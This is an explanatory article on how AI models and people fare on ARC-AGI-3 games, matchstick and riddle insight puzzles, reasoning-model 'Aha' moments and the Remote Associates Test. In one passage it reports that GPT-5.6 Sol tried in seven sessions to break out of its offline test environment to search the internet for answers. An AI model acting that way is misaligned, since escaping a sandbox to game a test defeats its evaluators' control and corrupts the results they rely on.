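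Writing rules this way is the same kind of abstraction as in the grid puzzles, since the rule leaves out the details of one screen and applies to the next level. It probably helps most with the standard harness, where a model can remember only what fits into its notes, because a good rule takes one line to write down and a full grid takes 4,096 numbers.

### Writing the game as a program

Other researchers went further and had models write the rules as working code. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that makes a model approach a game as a physicist would. The work has two parts. In state grounding, the model decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter. For example, it might treat a group of red cells as one block and track its position. In mechanism discovery,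 the model writes a program that predicts how those properties change after each action.

Schema checks the program against the moves already played. If the program predicts that the block moves one cell to the right, but the block actually stopped at a grey wall, the model has to revise the rule. Once the predictions match those moves, the model uses the program to plan before making real moves. It can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game without affecting its score, because only real moves count.

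Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are somewhat inflated, because when the first run of a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The official score is supposed to reflect a first encounter with each game.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects self-submitted results, lists three systems besides Schema that scored 99 per cent or more on the public games. One of them, Retrodict, accepts a hypothesis about the rules only if it can reproduce the recorded history of the game. Another, Sergey Rodionov's baseline1, builds and checks a program much as Schema does. An earlier version of baseline1 scored 41 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 58 per cent with GPT-5.5, so its score depended heavily on the model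 it used.

A model may not need to be told to write programs. Jeremy Berman, who had earlier built a solver for the static puzzles, gave Claude Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), his instructions never mentioned writing simulators or search programs. Opus 5 still wrote 269 programs, totalling nearly 12,700 lines. It made tools for reading the grid in all 25 public games, search functions in 23 and working simulators in nine. It finished 24 games on a single attempt, scored 96.2 per cent and cost about $540 to run.

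GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7 per cent in the same environment and used about three times as many actions. The final scores don't show that in seven of its 25 sessions it also tried to break out of its offline environment to look for answers on the internet, which Opus 5 never did.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games show how much the surrounding software can matter:

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
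|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Berman's coding environment | 73.7% |
| Schema, with weak games run again | 95.35% |

The reasoning settings varied, so the steps are only roughly comparable. All the runs also used games that had been public since March and are easier than the hidden ones.

### An open model without internet access

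As with the static puzzles, competition entries have to run offline, so they can't use the commercial models. Frieder's system for the static puzzles also has an ARC-AGI-3 version that runs a compressed open model from the Qwen family for up to nine hours on one graphics card.

Each of Frieder's agents forms a hypothesis about the rules and tests it with a short batch of actions. It then records the outcome in files that it can read and edit, which hold confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts. The files remain when the model's context (the text it can take in at once) fills up and the software has to start a new one. The list of ruled-out hypotheses saves the agent from using actions to test the same wrong idea twice.

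No part of the system trains on the test games. Frieder did use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results, on records of earlier runs, and one submission switched to the resulting weights after six hours. The best submission scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, which is provisional. The final ranking uses the fully private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent and that the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

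According to ARC Prize's account of the first milestone prizes, one prize-winning runner-up had its best run with all its extra components switched off, which suggests that adding components does not always help. Its author also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

### The model, or the model with its software?

When ARC Prize launched the test, it decided not to use specialised harnesses, software written to help a model play these games, for its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that had gone into the software. It argued that people solve the games on first contact, without tools or advice on strategy, and that a truly general AI system should not need special help either. The official prompt was therefore brief, and began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

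ARC Prize considered two kinds of overfitting. The first is preparing for the specific public games. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on these by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean. The second is preparing for this kind of game in general, by training on many imitations of the games or by building game-playing strategies into the harness.

ARC Prize's main evidence came from researchers it had hired to build harnesses around three public games. When it tested these harnesses on the other public games, the scores were either very high or very low. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that success with a harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the 97.1 per cent score also supports OpenAI's side of the argument, because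 it shows that Opus 4.6 could play almost perfectly a game on which it had scored zero in the official test.

OpenAI replied that a benchmark rarely measures a model by itself, because the score also depends on choices about what the model remembers, how long its history can get and how the instructions are worded. It argued that the fairest choices are the ones customers get in its products.

Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He granted that this might make comparisons between companies less even, but thought that acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

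The Decoder's headline misleadingly compares scores from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, so it might well have scored below Opus 5 on the same games.

Chollet's distinction separates Schema from retained reasoning, but it's less clear where Berman's environment belongs. Coding tools are general products available to any customer, and Berman added no code written for these games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar case for a general toolkit for building agents, and NVIDIA tested its general-purpose agent without adding a layer for modelling ARC games. Both companies sell to people who build agents, so they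 have a commercial interest in the result.

ARC Prize expected the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models' own services. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's reasoning models. ARC Prize acknowledges that a company may run its own tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them, so even the standard harness can't fully separate a model from its software.

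The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so it seems fair to let a model remember too. The adapter scores on the semi-private games are therefore good evidence that the strongest models can find the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The standard scores measure something narrower, how well a model can manage with only its own notes. That matters for long tasks, but a model with a low standard score may still be able to learn the rules.

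Neither score shows how the ability arose. As with the static puzzles, a model may have practised on many similar tasks before the test. A model that had learned a general routine for exploring small grid games might still struggle to work out an unfamiliar machine or office procedure. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who built the Duke harness, won the competition's best-paper prize with an approach that gives a model the complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. This approach could also help with unfamiliar machines and office procedures.

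### ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require the solver to come up with a new idea instead of applying a known one. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation.

A test of invention will be harder to score. Each level of ARC-AGI-3 has a definite end, so the designers could count the actions that people and models took to reach it. Coming up with a new idea has no definite end to count towards, and a test that rewarded only the ideas its designers had already thought of would not measure invention.

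## Can models solve puzzles that require a change of viewpoint?

An insight problem, such as the candle problem, usually gives the solver every necessary fact at the start, but the solver gets stuck because of how they interpret it. A player of the ARC games, by contrast, has to discover the rules by acting. Famous insight problems are hard to use on models because their solutions may be in the training data. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the solver came to see the problem differently or reached the solution some other way.

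### Getting stuck and getting unstuck

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson developed one of the main theories of restructuring. In his account, a misleading first reading brings the wrong knowledge to mind, and the solver reaches what he called an impasse, where every move they can think of fails. Useful moves come to mind once the solver represents the problem differently. In 1999 Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and two colleagues tested two ways the representation can change. In constraint relaxation, the solver gives up an assumption that the problem never stated. In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar unit into parts and recombines them.

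Their puzzles show a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, and the solver must make it true by moving one stick. These four examples are of increasing strangeness:

| False equation | Solution | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | A numeral that comes apart easily |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A numeral that people see as one piece |
| IV = III − I | IV − III = I | The signs |
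| III = III + III | III = III = III | The idea that an equation has one equals sign |

The first puzzle is easy because VII is made of V, I and I, which are all numerals, so a solver readily thinks of taking one stick away. In the second, the two crossed sticks of an X mean nothing separately, and few people think of sliding one across to make a V. That step is chunk decomposition. The third puzzle needs constraint relaxation, because school arithmetic teaches people to change numbers and leave the signs alone. Moving a stick from the equals sign to the minus sign swaps the two signs. In the last puzzle, the solver lays the upright stick of the plus sign flat to make a second equals sign.

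In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (Nasvytis and Fan, 2026), 189 people each tried five puzzles of this kind while talking aloud. They had four minutes per puzzle and were not shown the solutions to those they failed. Overall, they solved 47.5 per cent of the puzzles. Their success rate was highest, at 80.7 per cent, when they had to change an easily divided numeral, and lowest, at 19.2 per cent, when the solution was a tautology like III = III = III.

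One group got five puzzles that all needed the same kind of change in viewpoint, and the other got five that each needed a different kind. Both groups started with a solution rate of about 32 per cent. By the fifth puzzle the first group's rate had reached 75 per cent, while the second group's never rose above 39 per cent. People in the first group who had solved one puzzle solved 84 per cent of the rest, compared with 44 per cent in the second group, and took about half as long.

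In the recordings, people in both groups mentioned about two fewer possible moves on the first puzzle they solved than on those they had failed before it. After that first success, only the group with repeated puzzles began to name the type of puzzle or say it was like an earlier one, which suggests they had learned to recognise the type. Such remarks were rare, but rose from 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of what people said. Nasvytis and Fan treated the first success as a sign of restructuring, but did not ask people whether they had felt an "Aha!".

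Some psychologists doubt that insight needs a special process. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba studied the nine-dot problem, in which people must join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines have to extend beyond the square, which people seldom try. Most people still failed after Weisberg and Alba told them this, which suggests that the false assumption that the lines must stay inside the square was not all that held them back. James MacGregor and colleagues later argued that people choose whichever move seems to bring them closest to the goal, and look for another kind of move only when they see that they will fall short. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon took a position in between, describing insight as a search for a solution that moves from one representation of the problem to another.

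The think-aloud results fit either view. Solvers may have mentioned fewer wrong moves because they had a better representation of the puzzle, or because they stopped once they solved it and so had less time to mention other moves.

The disagreement matters for machines because a short program could solve all four puzzles above by trying every stick in every position. If insight is ordinary search, the program differs from a person mainly in speed and thoroughness. But if insight is restructuring, the programmer did the hard part by deciding that moving a stick can change a sign as well as a numeral, and that an equation can have two equals signs.

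### Matchsticks for models

Nasvytis, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, gave matchstick puzzles of the same types to gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It solved 68.1 per cent, more than the people did, but it had no four-minute limit and could use tens of thousands of tokens for each puzzle.

The researchers then tried to teach the model without changing its weights. Whenever it failed a practice puzzle, their software showed it the failed attempt next to a successful attempt at a similar puzzle and asked it for short written lessons. The software kept a lesson only if the model could then solve the puzzle it had failed. After practising on five puzzles, the model solved 87.3 per cent of new ones, and after ten it solved 90.7 per cent. One of the most useful lessons was that turning a minus sign into a second equals sign can make three equal terms. For example, in V =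 VI − V, moving the I onto the minus sign gives V = V = V.

The model did better once it had a reusable description of the trick, like the people who began to name the type of puzzle. It could write that description itself, so at least some of its earlier failures came from not thinking of the trick. Similarly, people who had read the fortress story often failed to use it until they got a hint. Adjusting the model's weights by rewarding correct answers left it at 59 to 64 per cent, although that method normally needs far more practice than Nasvytis and colleagues gave it.

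A second test uses ordinary digits, drawn with sticks as on a calculator display. *MathSticks* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could correct equations by moving one or two sticks. OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 60 per cent when given the equation as text and 38.5 per cent when given only the picture. GPT-4o solved none in either form. Three people working from the pictures averaged 91.7 per cent.

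The gap is weaker evidence about insight than it appears. The models had to see the sticks correctly and name each one by a code, and some answers failed only because they were in the wrong format. The difficulty also comes largely from the number of possible moves, which grows quickly when two sticks can move. All 14 models are from 2025 or earlier.

### Why famous riddles stopped being useful

Most early tests for machines used riddles and everyday problems instead. BRAINTEASER, a 2023 collection of multiple-choice puzzles, requires solvers to reject the obvious reading of a sentence or word. People got more than 90 per cent right and ChatGPT about 60. MacGyver, from the same year, has more than 1,600 practical problems that, like the candle problem, require using objects in unusual ways. GPT-4 often proposed physically impossible steps, as GPT-3 had done with the gumballs.

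Smaller studies gave models problems that psychologists had already used on people. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that two early GPT models solved neither of two problems that required step-by-step analysis but did better on five insight problems. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) used riddles that typically leave people with no answer, unlike trick questions, which tempt them into a wrong one. In one, a driver on an unlit road sees a cow with no moon out and the headlights off, because it is daytime.

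These tests soon became outdated. *The Nazonazo Benchmark* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 has since scored over 98 per cent on BRAINTEASER with a special prompt, and that developers now often train models on another well-known set of English riddles.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured how well nine models had memorised 30 popular riddles by giving them the first 40 per cent of each riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The models completed up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, and those that had memorised more riddles also solved more.

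### Changing the riddle

In one of these riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. Fascendini and colleagues changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which left nothing to explain, and still asked how this was possible. They altered all 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions of each to the nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

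| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Nine out of ten wrong answers to altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Models that had memorised a riddle better were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version.

Psychologists use the term "mental set" for the habit of reusing a familiar approach where it no longer fits. In Abraham Luchins's classic demonstration, people who had learned a long way of measuring out water with jugs kept using it when a much shorter one would do. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) applies this demonstration to language models. For a model that has memorised the cowboy riddle, the trick is the natural first reading, so finding the plain answer to an altered version requires a change of view. This makes the altered riddle something like an insight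 problem for a model, although it is trivial for a person.

The comparison is not entirely even, however. "How is that possible?" implies a puzzle, so it is reasonable to look for a trick. People saw the same wording, but each person answered three riddles of each kind in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each riddle separately. The models also answered without extended reasoning, yet some were less rigid than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the plain reading when it should have, and got 91 per cent right across both kinds.

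Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on reasoning models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They took 97 well-known logic puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, which changes all three remainders after division by three in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

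| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Every model did worse on the easier puzzles. On about a fifth of them, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer that closely followed the solution to the original puzzle.

To check whether the models could solve the trivial puzzles at all, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with a new setting, turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. All the models they tested did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o's score rose from 33 to 52 per cent, so resemblance to a famous puzzle accounts for many of its errors. o3's score rose from 75 to 80 per cent, a difference of only about three puzzles.

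Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *PHANTOM RECALL*, which tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The best of the models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variations, often confidently repeating the standard solution. Prompting for more structured reasoning helped but didn't close the gap. In all these studies, reasoning made models less likely to fall back on a familiar answer. None of the studies covers the strongest reasoning models of late 2026, so it is unknown how often those models still make this mistake.

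### Riddles in Japanese

Riddles that models are unlikely to have memorised allow a more direct test. Mizumoto and colleagues used *nazonazo*, wordplay riddles popular with Japanese children. A simple example is "What kind of *pan* can nobody eat?" *Pan* means bread, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan.

In a harder riddle, the solver must say where a samurai ran after cutting a person. The answer is in the written character for samurai, 侍, whose left part means "person". Cutting off that part leaves 寺, "temple", which is the answer. The solver must relax the assumption that the question is about an event and then break a character into pieces, which are the two steps that Knoblich and Ohlsson studied.

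The researchers took their riddles mainly from a Japanese website, choosing those it labels as junior-high-school or hard high-school level. They gave 120 of the riddles to 126 adults, who answered 20 each, and tested 38 models on the same 120 and 81 more. They told the models that the questions were riddles and asked for only a short answer.

People averaged 52.9 per cent, with a margin of error from 46.6 to 59.2 per cent, and GPT-5 was the only model to score within that range. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. On the full set of 201 riddles, models without reasoning training averaged an estimated 14.6 per cent and reasoning models an estimated 26.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 solved 22.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4 solved 30.3 and Grok-4 solved 37.6.

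The human average isn't very informative because few people scored near it. The most common scores were 0 and 20 out of 20. If that pattern reflects real skill, about half the participants were far better than GPT-5 at these riddles and the rest were far worse. But some of the zeros may come from people who gave up.

Models process text in fragments, which may hide how a word or character is built, but this does not seem to explain all their failures. Some models solved riddles that required taking a character apart, and many failures came later in the process.

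The riddles are public, so models may also have seen them in training. Mizumoto and colleagues found no sign of this. The website keeps questions and answers on separate pages, and most models scored too low to have seen the answers. The argument from low scores doesn't apply to GPT-5, the only model that did well. New riddles are easy to write, and testing models on a new set would settle the question. There don't seem to be published scores for any model newer than GPT-5, so it's unclear whether the models that now solve the ARC games can also solve these riddles.

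### Finding the answer and rejecting it

Sometimes a model wrote the right answer in its reasoning, failed to identify it as correct and gave a different one. Mizumoto and colleagues call this verification failure. They found many cases, for example in Claude Opus 4 and Grok-4, but their check was informal and they left it to later studies to measure how common the failure is.

In one case, Claude Opus 4 was looking for a word connected with a king. It came up with the correct answer, "parking", but rejected it as unrelated to "king". In another, it came up with *tabasuko*, the Japanese for Tabasco, and noted that the word contains *basu*, "bus", between *ta* and *ko*. This completed the wordplay, but the model kept looking for an answer.

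Expressions of excitement didn't reliably signal a good idea either. Claude Opus 4 wrote phrases like "Oh! I just..." more than a hundred times, mostly before ideas that it soon dropped. People can also have an "Aha!" moment about a wrong answer, but Mizumoto and colleagues judged people's sense of being right to be far more reliable.

This helps to explain why a model might do well on matchstick puzzles and badly on riddles. After changing XI to VI in a matchstick puzzle, a solver can check whether the sum is correct. A riddle's answer can't be checked this way, so the solver has to recognize that it fits. A model that can't do this gains little from thinking of the right answer.

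Some of these cases are probably less impressive than they sound, because a model that lists dozens of candidates will sometimes include the right one by luck, without understanding why it fits. The "parking" and *tabasuko* examples are better evidence because the model had found most or all of the wordplay. A model's written reasoning may also not match what it computes internally, although a model that was only justifying an answer it had already chosen would be unlikely to write out the right answer and reject it.

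### "Wait, let's re-evaluate"

Reports of "Aha!" moments in reasoning models go back to DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1. Its researchers noticed that a model in training would interrupt its reasoning with a phrase such as "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and then sometimes reach the right answer. This looks like restructuring, but the phrase could also be a habit of wording.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set out to tell the two apart. They trained small models by rewarding correct answers, saved snapshots along the way and gave each snapshot the same problems many times. The problems were cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. Under their definition, an "Aha!" moment on a given problem requires three things:

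- All earlier snapshots nearly always failed the problem.
- Earlier snapshots rarely changed approach while working on it.
- At the current snapshot, attempts that include a change of approach succeed more often than attempts in general.

GPT-4o decided which attempts contained a change of approach, with the help of cue words such as "wait", and it agreed well with human judges on a sample. Across more than a million attempts, about 6.3 per cent did. Only 1.79 per cent met the full definition. The table shows how the changes related to accuracy:

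| Model and task | Attempts with a change | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also report a combined accuracy of 16.44 per cent without a change of approach and 2.57 per cent with one. This comparison is misleading because most of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. The mathematics results are more informative, but models may change approach more often on hard problems, which they would fail anyway. When attempts at the same problem were compared, the gap in mathematics fell from about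 18 points to about 8, and the advantage on crosswords was no longer statistically reliable. Spontaneous changes of approach therefore don't seem to help these models, but it is less clear how much they hurt.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than leaving it to do so on its own. The researchers ran each problem a second time with the added instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second pass corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gains were larger on problems where the model had been least certain of its words the first time. Accuracy rose by less than half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour. So a small model can often do better on a second attempt, but it is bad at judging when to make one, which resembles the verification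 failures on the riddles.

These results can't safely be extended to the strongest reasoning models. The trained models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and training improved them only slightly, by four points in mathematics for the smallest. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the mathematics problems and again found that changes of approach were rare and brought no consistent benefit. But their detector relies on explicit phrases, so it would miss changes of approach that the model didn't state. Outside researchers also can't apply the full definition to commercial models, because it requires snapshots from the middle of training, which developers rarely release.

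## How is convergent thinking tested with words?

The best-known word test of convergent thinking is the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a fourth word that goes with three others. The American psychologist Sarnoff Mednick developed it in the 1960s to measure creativity. The strongest language models now solve nearly every item, but a program that only counts which words occur side by side can solve about two-thirds. Puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect* and the New York Times game Connections are harder to solve by counting, because their designers include words that seem to belong to more than one group.

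### Mednick's theory

In 1962 Mednick proposed that people think creatively by combining ideas that are not usually connected, and that the further apart the ideas are, the more creative the result. He thought creative people find this easier because of how their memory is organised. Each word brings other words to mind, some more strongly than others, and he called this ranking an associative hierarchy. In a steep hierarchy, "table" brings up "chair" and little else, while in a flat one "chair" is only slightly stronger than "leg" or "food", so the less obvious words are easier to reach.

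Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, tested this directly. Earlier researchers had mostly used the Remote Associates Test to decide who was creative, which is circular because the test measures association. Benedek and Neubauer instead used a divergent thinking test and self-descriptions. They gave 150 students six words, such as "street" and "king", and one minute per word to write down everything it brought to mind. They then compared the most and least creative thirds of the students.

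The hierarchies were almost identical, with both groups about equally likely to give each of the ten most common associations. The creative group wrote more words, about 16 a minute against 13. Its words were also less common, mostly because everyone's associations become less common as they go on and the creative group got further in the same time. Benedek and Neubauer concluded that creative people have much the same associations as others but reach them faster. Their method could compare only common associations, and the participants were students, not established artists or scientists.

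### From "chair" to "fair"

Mednick's items used several kinds of link between words. In 2003 Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman published 144 items of a single kind, in which the answer forms a compound word or a common phrase with each of the three cue words. They also reported how many people solved each item within time limits of 2 to 30 seconds. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, sorted the items into three bands:

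| Cue words | Answer | Share of people who solve items in this band |
|---|---|---|
| rocking, wheel, high | chair | Over 60% (easy) |
| print, berry, bird | blue | 20% to 60% (medium) |
| way, ground, weather | fair | Under 20% (hard) |

The first item is easy because "rocking" strongly suggests "chair", and the solver only has to check "wheelchair" and "high chair". In the third, no cue word strongly suggests "fair". Many people might think of "under", which forms "underway" and "underground" but fits "weather" only in the phrase "under the weather". "Fair" forms "fairway", "fairground" and "fair-weather", and means something different in each. In *The Road Not Taken*, Gupta, Jang and colleagues built a computer model of how people search for answers and argued that solving these items requires avoiding the very common words that come to mind first.

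### Solving the test by counting

A program can solve many of these items without knowing what any word means. Gross, Toivonen and colleagues, in *Lexical Creativity from Word Associations*, used a public list, compiled by Google, of how often pairs of words occur next to each other in a huge amount of text. Their program considers every word that occurs at least once beside each of the three cue words and chooses the one that is most probable given all three. It treats the cue words as independent of one another once the answer is fixed. Leaving out a constant, the score for a candidate answer *a* to the item "lick, mine, shaker" is

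score(*a*) = (*n*(lick, *a*) + 1) × (*n*(mine, *a*) + 1) × (*n*(shaker, *a*) + 1) ÷ (*n*(*a*) + 1)²

Here *n*(lick, *a*) is how often "lick" and the candidate occur side by side, in either order, and *n*(*a*) is how often the candidate occurs in any pair. With invented counts, three candidates might score as follows:

| Candidate | Beside "lick" | Beside "mine" | Beside "shaker" | In all pairs | Score |
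|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 19 | 99 | 49 | 9,999 | 0.001 |
| gold | 1 | 999 | 1 | 19,999 | 0.00001 |
| the | 999 | 9,999 | 999 | 999,999 | 0.01 |

"Salt" scores higher than "gold" because it fits all three cue words reasonably well, while "gold" fits only "mine". Dividing by the square of the candidate's total count lowers the scores of very common words, but "the" still scores highest here. Gross and colleagues found that such words caused many of the errors. Their program solved 54 per cent of 72 items kept aside for testing, and 66 per cent once they excluded words such as "the".

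Many of the remaining answers were nearly right, such as a plural where the answer key had a singular. The program also missed compounds that people write as one word, such as "sourpuss". It would probably have the same problem with "way, ground, weather", because "fairway" and "fairground" are single words.

Gross and colleagues compared the program's 66 per cent with an average of about 50 per cent for people. The comparison is rough because the human average comes from Bowden and Jung-Beeman's items, while the program solved items from two other collections. Still, Toivonen, Gross and colleagues (2012), in *On Creative Uses of Word Associations*, reasonably describe the test as very easy for a computer with access to such counts. They took the result as an encouraging sign that computers could do creative tasks, or at least help people with them.

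Their optimism has some support, because people seem to rely on similar information. In three experiments with 220 people in total, Connell and Banks (2026, *From Co-Occurrence to Creativity*) found that how often words occur together predicts people's performance on these tests, even for items whose links are not compound words. The program comRAT-C, which also works from word pairs, gives each item a probability of being solved. These probabilities correlate at between 0.3 and 0.52 with how easy people find the items (Olteţeanu, Schultheis and Dyer, 2017, *Computationally constructing a repository of compound remote associates test items*).

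But a program can use the same method as people without having whatever links the test to creativity in people. If Benedek and Neubauer are right, creative people reach their associations quickly, which could help them both on the test and in creative work. A program that looks up word counts has fast access to associations by design, and its score does not show whether it can select or develop an idea.

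### What the test measures in people

Even in people, the test is a doubtful measure of creativity. Solvers have to know the phrases, so scores depend partly on vocabulary and on having grown up with the language. *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition* also reports moderate to high correlations between test scores and measures of intelligence and problem solving.

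The evidence on originality is mixed. Gross and colleagues cite a study in which the test predicted how original people were in brainstorming. However, *Assessing creativity independently of language* found that people who did well on compound items listed more uses for everyday objects, and more varied ones, but not more original ones. *A Systematic Review of Creativity-Related Studies Applying the Remote Associates Test* reports that researchers still disagree about what kind of creativity the test assesses, although most treat it as a test of convergent thinking and scores are related to success on insight problems.

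### Model scores since 2023

In 2023 *Assessing the nature of large language models* reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did "surprisingly poorly", although the prompt explained the task with a worked example (fountain, baking and pop go with soda). Three years later Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave 30 of Bowden and Jung-Beeman's items to several dozen models without any examples. These are some of the results:

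| Model | Items solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 |

GPT-3.5's two results are hard to reconcile, but the model versions, items and wording may all have differed. The test no longer distinguishes stronger large models from weaker ones, since GPT-4o did as well as GPT-5.4. There is also a serious possibility that models saw the items and answers in training, because both have been in print since 2003.

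New items are easy to make. Olteţeanu and colleagues reversed their program to start from an answer and look for cue words, and generated about 17 million items. When 113 people tried 50 of these and 50 of Bowden and Jung-Beeman's, they solved 52 per cent of the new items and 53 per cent of the old ones. A researcher could give models a random selection of new items and see whether they score lower than on the old ones.

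Schapiro and colleagues also examined whether the test measures anything beyond a model's general ability. Models' scores on it correlated with their scores on three creative writing benchmarks, at 0.44 to 0.62. When the researchers removed the part of the writing scores that they could predict from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the correlations fell to between 0.08 and 0.28, and none was statistically reliable. One of the benchmarks covered only 21 models, so a modest correlation could have gone undetected. But the pattern resembles the one in people, whose scores also correlate with general intelligence.

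### Following the items through training

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues studied how the ability develops. They used two families of open models whose developers had released snapshots from different points in training. The Pythia models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The OLMo 3 model has 7 billion parameters and trained on nearly 20 times as much text. At each snapshot, the researchers gave the model the three cue words and measured the probability it assigned to each of the 144 answer words.

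The Pythia models began to prefer correct grammatical forms within the first 100 million tokens of training, but their representations of words settled only after about 100 billion. Even at the end of training, both families did badly on the three items in the table of difficulty bands. For "rocking, wheel, high", the models gave "rock" the highest probability, apparently because it repeats part of a cue word. For "way, ground, weather", they gave higher probabilities to words such as "air", "snow" and "sky" than to "fair".

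Shirin Abkenar and colleagues blame repetition and co-occurrence in the training data. Gross's program nevertheless succeeds using only co-occurrence, probably because it counts only words that stand directly next to a cue word and requires a link to all three cues. "Snow" and "weather" belong to the same topic and often appear in the same passage, but they don't form a compound, and an item's answer has to fit every cue.

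These were also base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and the prompt was an instruction. All the models in Schapiro's comparison had received that training, and the smaller ones still did badly. The study therefore shows how small models fail, but not whether GPT-4o solved 28 items because it had learned to combine the three constraints or because it had memorized the items.

### Sixteen words in four groups

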